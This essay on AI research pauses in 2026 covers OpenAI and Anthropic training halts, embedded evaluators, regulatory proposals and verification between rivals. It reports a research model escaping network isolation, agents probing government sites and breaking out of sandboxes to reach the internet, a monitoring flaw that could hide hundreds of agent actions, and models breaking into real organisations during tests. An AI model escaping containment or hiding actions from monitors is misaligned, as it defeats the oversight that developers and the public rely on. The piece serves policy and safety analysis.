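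Only OpenAI seems to have declared one of these thresholds crossed, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra with a High rating in November. OpenAI's Critical level would trigger a halt late. A six-week review could already take longer than a round of research at two to four times today's pace, while the Critical indicator requires fivefold progress. Three months at the fivefold pace would bring 15 months' worth of progress before the halt. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August and could set an earlier trigger.

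### The pauses of 2026

Companies stopped some work in 2026, but none said it was because a measure of research automation had crossed a threshold. OpenAI announced its first training pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes its new measures to concerns about the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August while it secured its training environments. It also restricted internal use of a long-horizon model, one that works for long periods without supervision.

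Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training in other environments could continue. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

OpenAI's second pause covered more of the research loop than its first. After a configuration error let a research model escape its network isolation in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and also stopped using them with tools. That would have stopped most research agents that ran on them. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

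During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found, cut off internet access for training and resumed training on 1 October. The pause was long enough for these repairs, though it lasted only about 6 per cent of a six-month round.

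The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had disclosed flaws they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

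Anthropic's latest delay is different because it came before the run began. The company moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company also plans to move more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and related work. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial". At the recent pace of 16 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks corresponds to a little under two points.

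In early December 2026, OpenAI's training pauses were over and Anthropic's delay was still in force. The delay applies to pretraining, so Anthropic's existing models can continue doing research.

### Outsiders inside the company

Much of this depends on what companies choose to disclose. That is the main argument for embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the largest US developers signed in September, advocates similar steps. The flaws that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI are good evidence that outsiders with access can find problems the company missed.

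Access alone doesn't let an evaluator stop anything. A company can also choose friendly evaluators or end the arrangement. Under Amodei's proposal, government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and the law would allow them to block training or use in some circumstances. Chan and colleagues compare embedded auditors to the federal supervisors of US banks, who don't need a bank's invitation. Embedded auditors would still need enough expertise to challenge the people they supervise, and many people with that expertise now work for AI companies.

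Giving a government power to stop research also creates a risk of favouritism. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow every company except one it favours. Published criteria, independent testers and a right of appeal would make this harder, although appeals take time, which matters if research is moving quickly.

Companies that help write the rules have their own interests. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought a bill Anthropic had drafted would make it harder to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic agreed to revise the bill. Amodei's November outline would keep companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules, and would let states pass stricter laws than the federal government.

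### Brakes and rivals

The US government opposes mandatory brakes. In September, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" and that people who wanted it to were trying to stop its progress because it led China "by a lot". He considers fears about AI overblown and has warned that strict rules could slow American progress. His argument has force, because if only American companies slowed down, the research would continue where American regulators have no say. A slowdown would also delay the benefits of AI, including medical treatments that could save lives.

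But a large lead also gives a country time to be careful. If the United States is a year ahead, a six-week delay uses about an eighth of its lead. Amodei makes a version of this argument for tighter export controls on chips, which he thinks would preserve the lead and give companies time for safety work. The argument is weaker for repeated delays. A 90-day wait in every round could use up a year's lead in four rounds, unless the rival slowed down too or research done during the wait made up for some of the lost time.

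The objection about delayed benefits is weaker against a waiting period than against a general pause. Doctors and scientists could use a new model while its developer was still waiting to use it for AI research. They would get its successor later, though, and they would lose more from the delay if each successor was much more useful than the last.

Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

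OpenAI's experience supports some kind of common rules. The company says that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it decided to pause without knowing whether rivals had comparable standards. Shared standards would reduce that disadvantage, but only for companies and countries that followed them.

An international agreement would need a way to check compliance. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, which is much less than an agreement to slow down. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare verification tools before they need them. Inspectors could look for large data centres and estimate how much power they use. They would have much more trouble detecting a better training method or a new model working on its successor, since both can run in a data centre they have already approved. To check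 for these, inspectors would need to see code and logs that companies and governments especially want to keep from their rivals.
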